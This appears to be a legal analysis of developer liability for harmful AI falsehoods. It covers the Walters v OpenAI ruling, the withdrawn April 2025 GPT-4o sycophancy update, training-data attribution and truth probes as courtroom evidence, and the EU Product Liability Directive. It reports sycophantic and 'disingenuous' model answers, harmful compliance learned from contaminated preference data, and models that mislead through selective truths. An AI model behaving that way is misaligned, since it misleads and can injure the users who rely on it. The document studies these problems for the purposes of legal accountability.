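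AEI's commentary welcomes the ruling because it gives developers a reason both to warn users and to reduce errors. But the incentive to warn may weaken the incentive to reduce errors. If a general warning is enough to defeat a claim, a developer gains little in court by also spending money on accuracy. Eric Goldman's blog similarly observes that if OpenAI's disclaimers suffice, there is no point in bringing this kind of suit.

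### How far the ruling reaches

The decision binds no other court, and its facts were unusually favourable to OpenAI because only one person read the output and he did not believe it. Lambert lists some questions the decision leaves open, including what happens if many people receive the statement, if they believe it, if the victim has told the company about it, or if the victim can prove a financial loss. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, raised several of these questions when it sued Google in March 2025. It alleges that customers cancelled after reading an AI-generated statement that the state's attorney general was suing the company.

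A claimant in England might lose on the same facts for another reason. Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that English law requires serious harm to reputation, which is hard to show when the only reader knew the statement was wrong. Tedone also doubts that warnings will continue to carry as much weight as they did in the Georgia court, because it becomes less plausible that a reasonable user would disregard AI systems' output as the systems become more accurate and more people rely on them at work.

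The woman who asked about her medicines is in a much stronger position than Walters because she believed the answer and it injured her. Riehl had also received warnings from ChatGPT, in the same conversation, that it could not open his link and had no information on events after September 2021. Those warnings applied directly to the summary he was asking for, whereas a line at the bottom of the screen saying that the assistant can make mistakes does not help a patient work out which answer to doubt.

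### What other developers do

Judge Cason measured OpenAI against its own profession, because Georgia law defines negligence in defamation by the skill and care that a reasonable publisher would use. According to Eric Goldman's blog, the problem with doing this for AI is that OpenAI is prominent enough to more or less set the industry standard, so it will nearly always meet that standard, while a smaller company without its resources may not. Lawyers could also argue at great expense about which companies belong to the industry, and whether one of them should have adopted a new method that is better than the usual ones.

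In ordinary negligence, a defendant cannot win just by showing that everyone else did the same. The classic American authority is another of Hand's judgments, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs without working radios missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter, and lost their barges in a gale off New Jersey. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand still held the owners liable because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful device, and the courts have to decide what care requires. English courts give more weight to accepted practice when they judge doctors and other professionals, but since *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) the practice must also stand up to logical analysis.

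Industry custom helps a claimant more than a developer. If most companies run a certain test, a company that skips it has to explain why, since its competitors could evidently afford it. If no company runs the test, the claimant can still argue that the whole industry was careless, but she will need convincing evidence that the test was cheap and effective.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Outsiders rarely learn how a developer weighed its tests before a release. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered and agreed with users too readily. The company explained what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and, on 2 May, the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

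The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI had put the model through several kinds of review:

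- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality generally gave good results.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. The company also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Tests for hallucination and deception served mainly to track progress.
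- Expert staff spent time talking to the model. Some were concerned about a change in its tone and style, and some thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of OpenAI's pre-release tests for the GPT-4o update measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing that risk in the model for some time and were researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on it. OpenAI went with the good test results over its experts' unease and released the update. It later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

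The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Suppose a user had asked about her medicines that weekend and been injured by a reassuring answer. To prove breach, she would rely mainly on OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy. A 2023 study of sycophancy by Sharma and colleagues had found that human ratings favour agreement, and OpenAI then added a new source of human ratings without measuring its effect on agreement. The test would have cost little. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a test costing $1 million (an invented figure) would have come to a fifth of a cent per user. The company also had no need to hurry, because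 the previous version was already in service and a delay would only have postponed an improvement.

OpenAI's lawyers would reply that reasonable people make wrong decisions. The company had used several independent kinds of review, and most favoured release. The experts had complained about tone, not about false or dangerous answers, and hardly anything would be launched if a vague feeling were enough to stop it. Until then sycophancy had seemed more of an irritation than a danger. OpenAI wrote that even a year earlier it had not seen people use ChatGPT so much for deeply personal advice, which would have made the expected loss look smaller at the time. It also noticed the problem within three days and reversed the update.

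OpenAI could also object to some of the evidence. American courts generally don't let a claimant use safety improvements made after an accident to prove earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. That rule would exclude OpenAI's promises of better testing, but perhaps not its account of what it knew before the release.

On these facts, the claimant seems to have a stronger argument than OpenAI about the missing test, but a weaker one about the experts' unease. A company that knows of a specific risk, changes its training in a way that could increase it, and releases the model without measuring that risk has skipped an obvious and inexpensive precaution. Still, both posts are OpenAI's own account. Internal records might show that someone proposed a test and was overruled, or that the tests available at the time were too crude to be useful.

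In the first post, OpenAI described the updated model's replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". The word "disingenuous" could also weaken a developer's plea of honest error, because it suggests that the model was not sincere. A blog post does not establish what a model believed, but a claimant's lawyer would certainly quote it in court.

### Releases after May 2025

Courts judge care by what people could have known at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed after operations in 1947 because disinfectant had seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass ampoules. Nobody in the profession knew this could happen until a book described it in 1951. The Court of Appeal held that the hospital had not been negligent. Denning LJ said that "we must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles", but added that a hospital that made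 the same mistake after the danger was known would be negligent.

OpenAI's posts may come to serve the same role as that book. Since May 2025, a developer that trains on users' ratings can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen the effect on sycophancy, or that good results in general tests and user trials were enough to rule it out. This is clearest for OpenAI, but its competitors read such posts too, and a court could expect them to learn from a failure that newspapers covered widely. The knowledge also matters for models that were already in use, since a developer that discovers a gap in its tests can run the missing test on them.

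OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and start treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or a matter of judgement and user trials looked good. These promises were voluntary, but a company that has publicly called a precaution necessary will find it hard to argue later that it was too burdensome.

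Other evidence of custom supports the same conclusion. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models, and Anthropic's tests included sycophancy. OpenAI also published sycophancy scores when it released GPT-5 that August. A developer that released a health assistant in 2026 without any such test would therefore have fallen short of the practice of at least two of its largest competitors. It is less certain that their practice sets a standard for small companies, which may only fine-tune a model that somebody else trained. A court might find it reasonable for these companies to rely on the original developer's tests of general behaviour, but not to skip tests of the medical knowledge they added themselves.

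Official guidance is less detailed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2024 Generative AI Profile lists confidently stated false content as a risk and suggests ways to measure it, but following it is voluntary. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI devotes most of its safety chapter to catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and barely covers ordinary wrong answers. The attorneys general's letter of December 2025 addresses sycophancy directly, but it is a request from prosecutors, not a rule. None of these documents sets an acceptable error rate for answers about medicines, so a court would still have to weigh the cost of each check.

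### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues would judge the statement instead of the developer. They define a negligent falsehood as a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where it should have been feasible for an AI system to understand this. The standard refers to likelihood because society doesn't always know what is false, and it covers only falsehoods that AI of the time could have recognised because no system can recognise them all.

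To apply this standard to the health assistant, evaluators would first need the best available evidence on whether the two medicines are safe together. They would then decide how much doubt is acceptable. Evans and colleagues expect the limit to vary with context and to become stricter as AI improves. They note that even a statement more than 50 per cent likely to be true could be unacceptable if the system made it with much more confidence than it deserved. For example, the assistant might answer with a flat "yes, they're safe" when it put the chance at 60 per cent.

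To judge feasibility, Evans and colleagues would consider the information the system had, how well contemporary AI could understand the subject, and the standards of evidence in the field. Evaluators can assess the second factor by comparing similar models. If they put the same question to five such models and four warn about the combination, the developer can't easily say that AI was not yet good enough to give that warning.

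In variant A the assistant had only the old drug reference, and its answer was reasonable on that information. If evaluators judged the answer only by what the assistant had, a developer could protect itself by keeping its model badly informed. The standard works only if evaluators also count the information the developer should have supplied, which in variant A includes the newer edition.

Evaluators applying this standard would not ask whether a system made a statement out of sincere belief, to flatter the user or to promote a product. A developer therefore could not use honest error as a defence. The model's belief is also irrelevant to a legal claim for negligence, but such a claim differs from this standard in other ways.

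| | Negligence in law | Negligent falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the judgement | The developer's conduct | The statement |
| Central question | Did the developer take reasonable care? | Could an AI system feasibly have recognised that the statement was too likely to be false? |
| Harm | The claimant must prove it | Irrelevant |
| Cost of preventing the error | Part of the question of breach | Matters only indirectly, through what is feasible |

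A developer's carelessness and its model's negligent falsehoods can each occur without the other. Suppose a developer tests its assistant on every drug interaction in the current reference and corrects each error it finds. A user then asks about one of the medicines by an old brand name, and the assistant gives a wrong answer that most rival models would have got right. That answer is a negligent falsehood, but the developer may well have taken reasonable care. Another developer runs no tests, and by luck its model makes no mistakes about medicines, or refers every question to a pharmacist. That developer was careless, even though its model states no negligent falsehoods.

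An official finding that an assistant had stated a negligent falsehood would therefore help a claimant by showing that the error was avoidable. To win her case, she would still have to show that the developer should have avoided it.

### Whether such standards reward truth

Critics of the proposal object that evaluators can't observe whether a statement is true, only whether it looks credible to them. A developer that wants to pass will train its model to make statements that look credible. The standard therefore rewards false statements when the evaluators mistakenly believe them.

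Variant D shows how this could happen. According to all the medical sources, the two medicines are safe together. If a model worked out from raw patient data that they aren't and warned the user, evaluators who rely on the medical literature would mark its true warning as a suspected falsehood, but they would pass the assistant's false reassurance. If developers then trained their models both to satisfy these evaluators and to be honest, the models might develop the strategic delusion that Evans and colleagues wanted to avoid, because believing the evaluators' mistake would earn both rewards.

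A second objection is that a model can mislead people without stating anything false. A health assistant could correctly tell the user that both medicines are widely prescribed and have good safety records, without mentioning that they interact. If a standard punishes only false statements, training may push models towards statements that are true but selective, and users may be less wary because they have heard that the system meets a standard. The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues gives this some support.

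Evans and colleagues anticipated some of this, accepting that every method of judging truth will make errors and that political interests might capture the evaluators. They would target only egregious untruths, let AI systems propose unconventional views so long as they remain truthful, and avoid tying evaluators closely to their own past decisions. That would help the model in variant D if it presented its warning as a suspicion based on patient data. They suggest countering selective truth with follow-up questions, such as whether a trusted third party would find the earlier answer misleading. Testers could ask that question thousands of times before release, though an anxious patient is unlikely to think of it.

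In *AMA on Truthful AI*, an online question-and-answer session held soon after the proposal appeared in 2021, someone asked the team how they would tell whether politicians and company heads inspired by the paper would increase the pressure on AI systems to believe false things. The team replied, in part, that some regulation was likely anyway, particularly if AI systems repeatedly deceived people in new ways, so it would be better to base it on a good understanding of the options. They did not yet have a particular regulation to recommend. This is a fair answer to anyone who hopes for no rules at all, but it doesn't show that evaluators would avoid pressuring AI systems to believe false things.

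The objections have less force against a negligence claim. A court considers one disputed statement after the event, often when the truth has become clear, and asks whether the developer acted sensibly given what people knew beforehand. Misleading omissions also count if they caused harm that a careful developer would have prevented. However, courts act only after somebody has been hurt, and only if that person can afford to sue.

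### Variants A, B and D

The developer in variant A was probably careless, because it could easily have compared its drug reference with the newer edition. If that comparison cost $5,000 and each injury costs $30,000, even a one-in-five chance of preventing a single injury would justify it. Its rivals' use of old editions would not excuse the developer, just as common practice did not excuse the tug owners. The developer has a better defense if the new edition came out after training had finished. Its liability would then depend on how soon a reasonable company would have checked for updates and corrected the model, and a company selling medical answers could not wait long.

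Whether Variant B falls short of reasonable care depends more on timing and on what the developer knew. Raters without medical training can judge whether an answer is clear or polite, so choosing them is not careless in itself. It becomes careless when their votes also decide what the assistant says about drug safety and nobody checks the result. A developer that trained a model in 2020 might say that the danger of rewarding agreement was not yet well known, but one that released a model after May 2025 could not say this.

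But the developer in variant B has a problem that does not depend on the date. In this variant the model came to believe the falsehood, so it gave the wrong answer even to neutral questions, and an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed the error if it had included this pair of medicines. A sycophantic model that still knew the truth would have passed that test, and only a test with hopeful or insistent users would have caught it. Doctors could not check all 499,500 possible pairs among 1,000 medicines by hand, but software could put the known dangerous pairs to the assistant and compare its answers with a drug database. If the developer never did that, it missed an error that was easy to find, and proof that the model was sincere would help the claimant show this.

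In variant D there was no breach, because any reasonable estimate of Hand's $P$ would have been close to zero. The answer might change if hospitals had already reported a cluster of similar injuries and the developer had access to the reports. The claimant could also object that the assistant told her the medicines were safe together, when the sources supported only "no known interaction". Training it to use the more cautious phrase would have taken very little effort. Failing to do so may have been a small failure of care, but she would probably have taken both medicines even if it had used that phrase.

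## Proving that a training choice caused the false belief and the harm

A developer that trained its model carelessly owes the injured user nothing if careful training would not have prevented the injury. The standard English example is *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1968). Three night watchmen began vomiting after drinking tea, and a hospital's duty doctor sent them home without examining them. One died of arsenic poisoning hours later. The hospital had been negligent, but his widow lost her claim because he would have died even if the doctor had seen him.

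The user of the health assistant has to prove four links in a chain:

1. The developer's training choice gave the model its false belief.
2. Because of that belief, the model told her that the two medicines were safe together.
3. She relied on the answer when she took both.
4. The combination caused her injury.

Each of the four links has to be more likely than not. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be only 41 per cent. But judges don't usually multiply the probabilities, because once they find a fact more likely than not, they treat it as established and turn to the next.

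Courts already decide questions of reliance and injury in claims against doctors and drug companies. The chat log would show when she asked, and the developer might answer that her own doctor had already told her to take both medicines. A developer who pleads honest error has more or less conceded that the belief led to the answer, since its case is that the model reported what it believed. Courts are less familiar with the question of whether a training choice caused the belief.

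### Linking a belief to a training choice

The cheapest method uses checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. An expert tests the copies from before and after each stage with the same neutral questions. If the answer about the combination changes from "dangerous" to "safe" after fine-tuning, something in the fine-tuning caused the change. The comparison can't show which document was responsible. If the developer made several changes at once, as OpenAI did in its GPT-4o update, it also can't separate their effects.

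Retraining comes closer to answering the court's question. The expert repeats the suspect stage with different data and checks whether the false belief still appears. Most research removes the suspect data, but a negligence claim depends on what a careful developer would have done instead. In variant A, a careful developer would have fine-tuned on the newer drug reference, so the expert does the same. If the model still calls the combination safe, perhaps because it also learned this from hundreds of old web pages, the outdated reference made no difference.

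Training is partly random, so the expert would repeat it several times. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability $p_1$ after the developer's training and $p_0$ after careful training. The share of false answers that the careless choice caused is then

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

provided that the careless choice never corrected an answer that careful training would have got wrong. The share exceeds one half when the careless choice more than doubles the rate of false answers, a threshold that some courts have accepted in cases about toxic chemicals. In an invented example of preference feedback, a weak penalty let the rate of false reassurance rise from 20 to 94 per cent. The feedback would have caused 79 per cent of the false answers, and the user would succeed on this link. With a stronger penalty the rate rose only to 27 per cent, so the share is 26 per cent and she would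 probably lose, although the raters' mistake was the same.

The money at stake in an injury claim would usually justify the cost of repeating one fine-tuning stage on a drug reference. Hardly any claim would justify repeating the pretraining of a large commercial model, so for beliefs acquired in pretraining an expert would have to trace the model's answer back to the training examples.

### Tracing an answer to training examples

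Researchers call this training data attribution. Many versions of it use gradients. A gradient is a list of the small changes to a model's numbers that would make it better at predicting a passage. If $g_d$ is the gradient for a training document and $g_q$ is the gradient for the disputed answer, the simplest score is

$$g_d \cdot g_q = \sum_k g_{d,k}\, g_{q,k}$$

A high score means training on the document pushed the model's numbers in a direction that made the answer more likely. In a toy model with two numbers, if the outdated drug entry had the gradient (3, 1) and the answer had the gradient (2, 1), the score would be 7. A recipe with the gradient (−1, 2) would score 0. Some methods add up these scores over several checkpoints. Others, called influence functions, estimate how the model would have changed if the developer had left the document out.

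Real gradients can contain billions of numbers, so the method takes a lot of computation. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that ran several attribution methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four high-end graphics processors. The software was on average 3.2 times as fast as its best competitor. But each timed run covered only 512 passages of 512 tokens, about 260,000 tokens in all, while pretraining data can contain trillions.

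The computation needed also depends on when the developer starts collecting evidence. According to *Traceprop* (2026), preparing to trace a finished model's answers takes one or two extra passes through the whole training set, which often require more computation than the fine-tuning did. Training already computes the necessary gradients but then discards them. The *Traceprop* software saves compressed versions during training. A developer that planned ahead could therefore keep usable evidence with fairly little extra computation, but would need much more to reconstruct it after a claim.

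Another approach avoids computing a gradient for every document. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), researchers made one version of a model more likely to produce a given output and another version less likely to, then looked for training documents that the two versions predicted differently. The results agreed strongly with those from models retrained from scratch.

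Retraining is also the best check on a tracing method, because the method's scores only estimate each example's influence. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports such a check on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that had learned malicious behaviour from bad fine-tuning data. When researchers removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model, the behaviour fell substantially on every dataset. But the simplest scoring method sometimes completely missed the harmful examples in unfamiliar kinds of dataset, such as school mathematics problems. An expert who relied on that method alone could clear a dataset that had caused the behaviour.

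### When no single example is responsible

For preference feedback, Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, combine checkpoints with tracing. They worked on OLMo 2, an open model that had learned to comply with harmful requests when something distracting accompanied them. Nobody had planted this behaviour, which came from contaminated preference data. The method has three steps:

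1. Measure how the model's internal activity on a set of test questions changed, on average, between the checkpoints before and after preference training.
2. For each pair of rated answers, measure the difference in activity between the preferred answer and the rejected one.
3. Rank the pairs by how closely that difference points in the same direction as the overall change.

Removing the highest-ranked pairs and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63 per cent. Switching the labels, so that the rejected answer counted as the preferred one, reduced it by 78 per cent. Xiao and Aranguri could do this because OLMo 2's data and checkpoints are public. A claimant against a commercial developer would need a court order to get its data and checkpoints.

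The same method failed on sycophancy, which matters more for variant B. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that removing 60,000 pairs, twice as many as Xiao and Aranguri removed, did not make the model less sycophantic. It concludes that the cause was probably spread thinly across the data.

A claimant in variant B may therefore never find a particular set of ratings that caused the false belief. She doesn't strictly need one, because the developer chose to train on the ratings as a whole, and checkpoints can show the effect of that choice. But she should be careful about which precaution she says the developer omitted. If she says it should have filtered its ratings, the developer can reply that filtering would not have worked, and she would fail on causation as Barnett's widow did. If she says it should have tested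 the assistant on dangerous drug pairs and held back the release, the failed filtering experiment doesn't weaken her case.

### How proof of sincerity helps the claimant

A developer has to open its model and training records to examination to prove that the model was sincere, and much of the resulting evidence can support the negligence claim against it.

| The developer's evidence | What it suggests about sincerity | How the claimant can use it |
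|---|---|---|
| The model gives the same answer to many neutral questions | The belief was stable | A routine accuracy test would have caught the error |
| The answer changed between two checkpoints | The model held the belief before the user asked | The cause lies in one training stage |
| The fine-tuning documents state the falsehood | The model could have learned it as a fact | The developer chose those documents |
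| A truth probe classifies the statement as true | The model did not secretly disbelieve it | Applied to older checkpoints, the probe may date the belief |

In variant A, the user could plead deceit and, in the alternative, negligence. The two are inconsistent, since deceit requires that the company knew or didn't care and negligence that it was merely careless, but courts let a claimant plead both when she can't yet tell which is true. She would need some basis for the deceit claim, because an English barrister may not allege fraud without credible material. Suppose she has an email in which a manager mentions that a new edition of the drug reference is due.

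The developer pleads honest error. Its engineers report that the finished model answered "safe" to all 20 neutral questions, and that a truth probe agrees. To show that the model really learned this and wasn't just repeating a phrase, they add that the checkpoint from before fine-tuning answered "safe" only 3 times out of 20. (All the results in this example are invented.)

The claimant's lawyers would accept most of this evidence. On deceit, they would reply that the claim depends on the company's own state of mind. On negligence, the checkpoints rule out the developer's best argument against causation, that the model had already learned the falsehood from the internet. The claimant's expert then fine-tunes 20 copies of the earlier checkpoint on the newer edition, and only 2 give the false answer that the combination is safe. Fine-tuning on the old edition produces that answer every time,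 so the careless choice of the old edition accounts for about 90 per cent of the false answers.

A judge would probably find for the claimant in negligence but dismiss the deceit claim unless the manager had deliberately avoided the new edition. The developer would have done better to rely on its staff's own belief that the reference was current, because then nobody would have had to explain where the model's error came from.

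Even if a developer keeps quiet about its model, English and American courts can order it to hand over relevant documents that damage its case, including checkpoints and training data that existed before the dispute. Experiments that a party's lawyers commission for the lawsuit are usually privileged until that party relies on them. If the developer pleads the model's sincerity, it gives up that protection and pays its own experts to explain the model to the other side.

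In variant D the same openness helps the developer, because its records would show current sources, a sensible testing programme and no hint of an interaction.

### What truth probes cannot settle

Even a favourable probe result is open to challenge. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two kinds of probe. One learns from statements that people have labelled true or false. The other uses no labels and searches the model's activity for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one, as a measure of truth should. Both generalised badly to statements containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that a probe could pass such tests and still track something other than truth, because a property such as "people commonly believe this" can fit the same pattern.

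Later work answered part of this criticism. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) traced the trouble with negation to a second pattern that reverses when a sentence is negative, and trained probes that account for it. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reported that probes can track truth even where true statements are not the most likely text.

An expert could test the health assistant's probe on popular misconceptions that the model reliably rejects. If the probe classifies those as false, it isn't simply measuring popularity. It's much harder to tell whether the probe detects truth or only agreement with medical references, because nearly everything the model has learned about drugs comes from medical writing. That may not matter much in court, since a pharmacist who believes whatever the reference says is also sincere. It matters more whether the model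 uses the information the probe detects. A probe alone doesn't establish such use, which Herrmann and Levinstein later made one of their conditions for calling an internal pattern a belief.

Even a perfect probe would give the same reading in variants A and D, so better probes would not show whether the developer had good grounds for what it taught the model.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

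Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), liability is strict. The injured person has to prove only that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, so she doesn't have to trace the error to a training choice. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The Directive also makes proof easier. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. According to the recitals, the explanatory notes that introduce the Directive, this includes new documents that the developer has to compile from existing evidence. A court could probably order a list of every training document that mentions both medicines, but an order to retrain the model would go well beyond compiling existing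 evidence.

A court must presume some facts, though the developer can rebut each presumption:

- The product was defective if the developer fails to disclose evidence as required, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
- The defect caused the damage if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
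- Either fact, or both, if the claimant would still face excessive difficulty in proving it after disclosure, usually because the technology is complex, and she shows that it is likely.

The recitals give explaining the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such a difficulty.

The user's main problem would be the boundary between software and information, because AI systems count as products but the recitals say that information does not. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The court held under the previous directive that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

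An assistant's wrong answer is probably a symptom of badly designed software, because generating text is the assistant's function. A developer could argue that the answer is the same sort of thing as the horseradish advice, but that advice appeared in a column, which was finished text. The recitals support treating the answer as a symptom of bad design, because they make a manufacturer liable for harmful behaviour when it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. No court has yet had to decide this question under the new rules.

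In variant D, the developer would rely on the state-of-knowledge defence, which requires it to prove that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so the developer can't argue that its own staff were unaware. It must prove this for the whole time the product is under its control, which includes any time it can still update the product. If a journal published the interaction in March and the user asked in June, the defence would probably fail, even though the developer had trained the model on the best sources available at the time. Countries may keep existing laws that exclude this defence, and may add narrow exceptions for particular kinds of product.

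The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used professionally. It also excludes purely financial loss, so the plumber who missed his tax deadline could not recover that loss under it. A developer cannot exclude this liability by contract, and a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. Claimants who sue for negligence don't get the Directive's presumptions. The European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault but withdrew it in 2025.

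### Which products and which countries

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text applied them only to products from after 9 December, and the old directive covered only products from before that date, so neither covered a product launched on 9 December. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed this gap.

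An assistant launched before the new rules apply stays under the old ones, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a later substantial modification or update could bring an existing product under the new rules. A routine correction would hardly be substantial, but retraining a general chatbot to give dosage advice might well be if the developer had not foreseen that use in its original risk assessment.

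A private party normally can't rely on a directive against another private party until it becomes national law, and many countries are late. In Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published in early November, only Hungary and Croatia had finished, and 13 of the 27 member states, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. The count of finished countries leaves out Germany, which published its Act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland still had no published draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In a country without a new law, the injured user would depend on existing rules, which judges must read in line with the Directive as far as they can.

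The national versions also differ. Germany lets courts order disclosure from third parties, which could include the company that supplied a training dataset. It also has a procedure in which an independent expert examines secrets such as training data and at first discloses the results only to the opposing side's lawyers. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", so a claimant there needs to show only that proof is difficult.

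Northern Ireland must adopt the Directive under the UK's post-Brexit arrangements, but the rest of the UK does not have to. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October 2026 that software and AI should count as products under the UK's own strict liability rules. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the Commission's final report is due in late 2027, and the government will then decide whether to legislate.

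### Whether developers will stop looking

If a developer's own tests can be used to prove a claim against it, the developer may run fewer tests. This worry is reasonable, particularly for deceit, because a company that finds a dangerous answer and leaves it in place risks liability for deceit, while one that never tested for it would usually be liable only for negligence. Lawyers might therefore advise engineers not to test what the model believes about medicines.

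That advice would protect a developer poorly against a negligence claim, because failing to run an obvious, cheap test is itself a breach. It would also sometimes fail to prevent a finding of causation. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had failed to measure the noise on its ships, so an employee's widow had no measurements to prove that the noise had damaged his hearing. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant whose breach of duty deprives a claimant of evidence risks adverse findings. A developer that should have tested its assistant's drug advice, and didn't, would therefore struggle to defend itself by pointing to the lack of test results.

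Other rules leave more room for deliberate ignorance. American federal courts can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable, but only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. Deleting old checkpoints to save storage, before anyone has complained, would probably not qualify. The Directive requires a developer to disclose only evidence at its disposal, so one that never made records would not trigger the presumption for non-disclosure. The claimant would have to rely on the presumption for excessive difficulty instead, and show that a defect was likely.

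Record-keeping duties can close much of this gap. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training, testing and evaluation results, with some exceptions for open models. Under the Directive, a court also presumes a defect if a product lacks logging that the law requires. Such duties should specify which records to keep, such as checkpoints, dataset versions and dates, but not how to analyze them. Dickinson warns that early regulation of technology can lock in early designs. If a law had prescribed one tracing method in 2025, it might already look dated.

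Disclosure can also benefit developers who investigated. At a hearing described in the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), the law professor Gerhard Wagner argued that the prospect of compulsory disclosure gives defendants a reason to show their evidence before a lawsuit, to deter hopeless claims. The developer in variant D could do that, but the one in variant A could not, although it might settle sooner.

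A safe harbour would go further by keeping some test results out of court. American hospitals already have one under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which generally privileges the error analyses they prepare for specialist safety organisations, but not patients' medical records. An equivalent for AI could protect a developer's investigation of a false belief if the developer promptly corrected the error and told affected users. Claimants could still obtain checkpoints and training data, which, like medical records, would not be privileged. The safe harbour should not cover a developer that found the error and left the model in service, because protection would deprive injured users of the best evidence that the developer knew.
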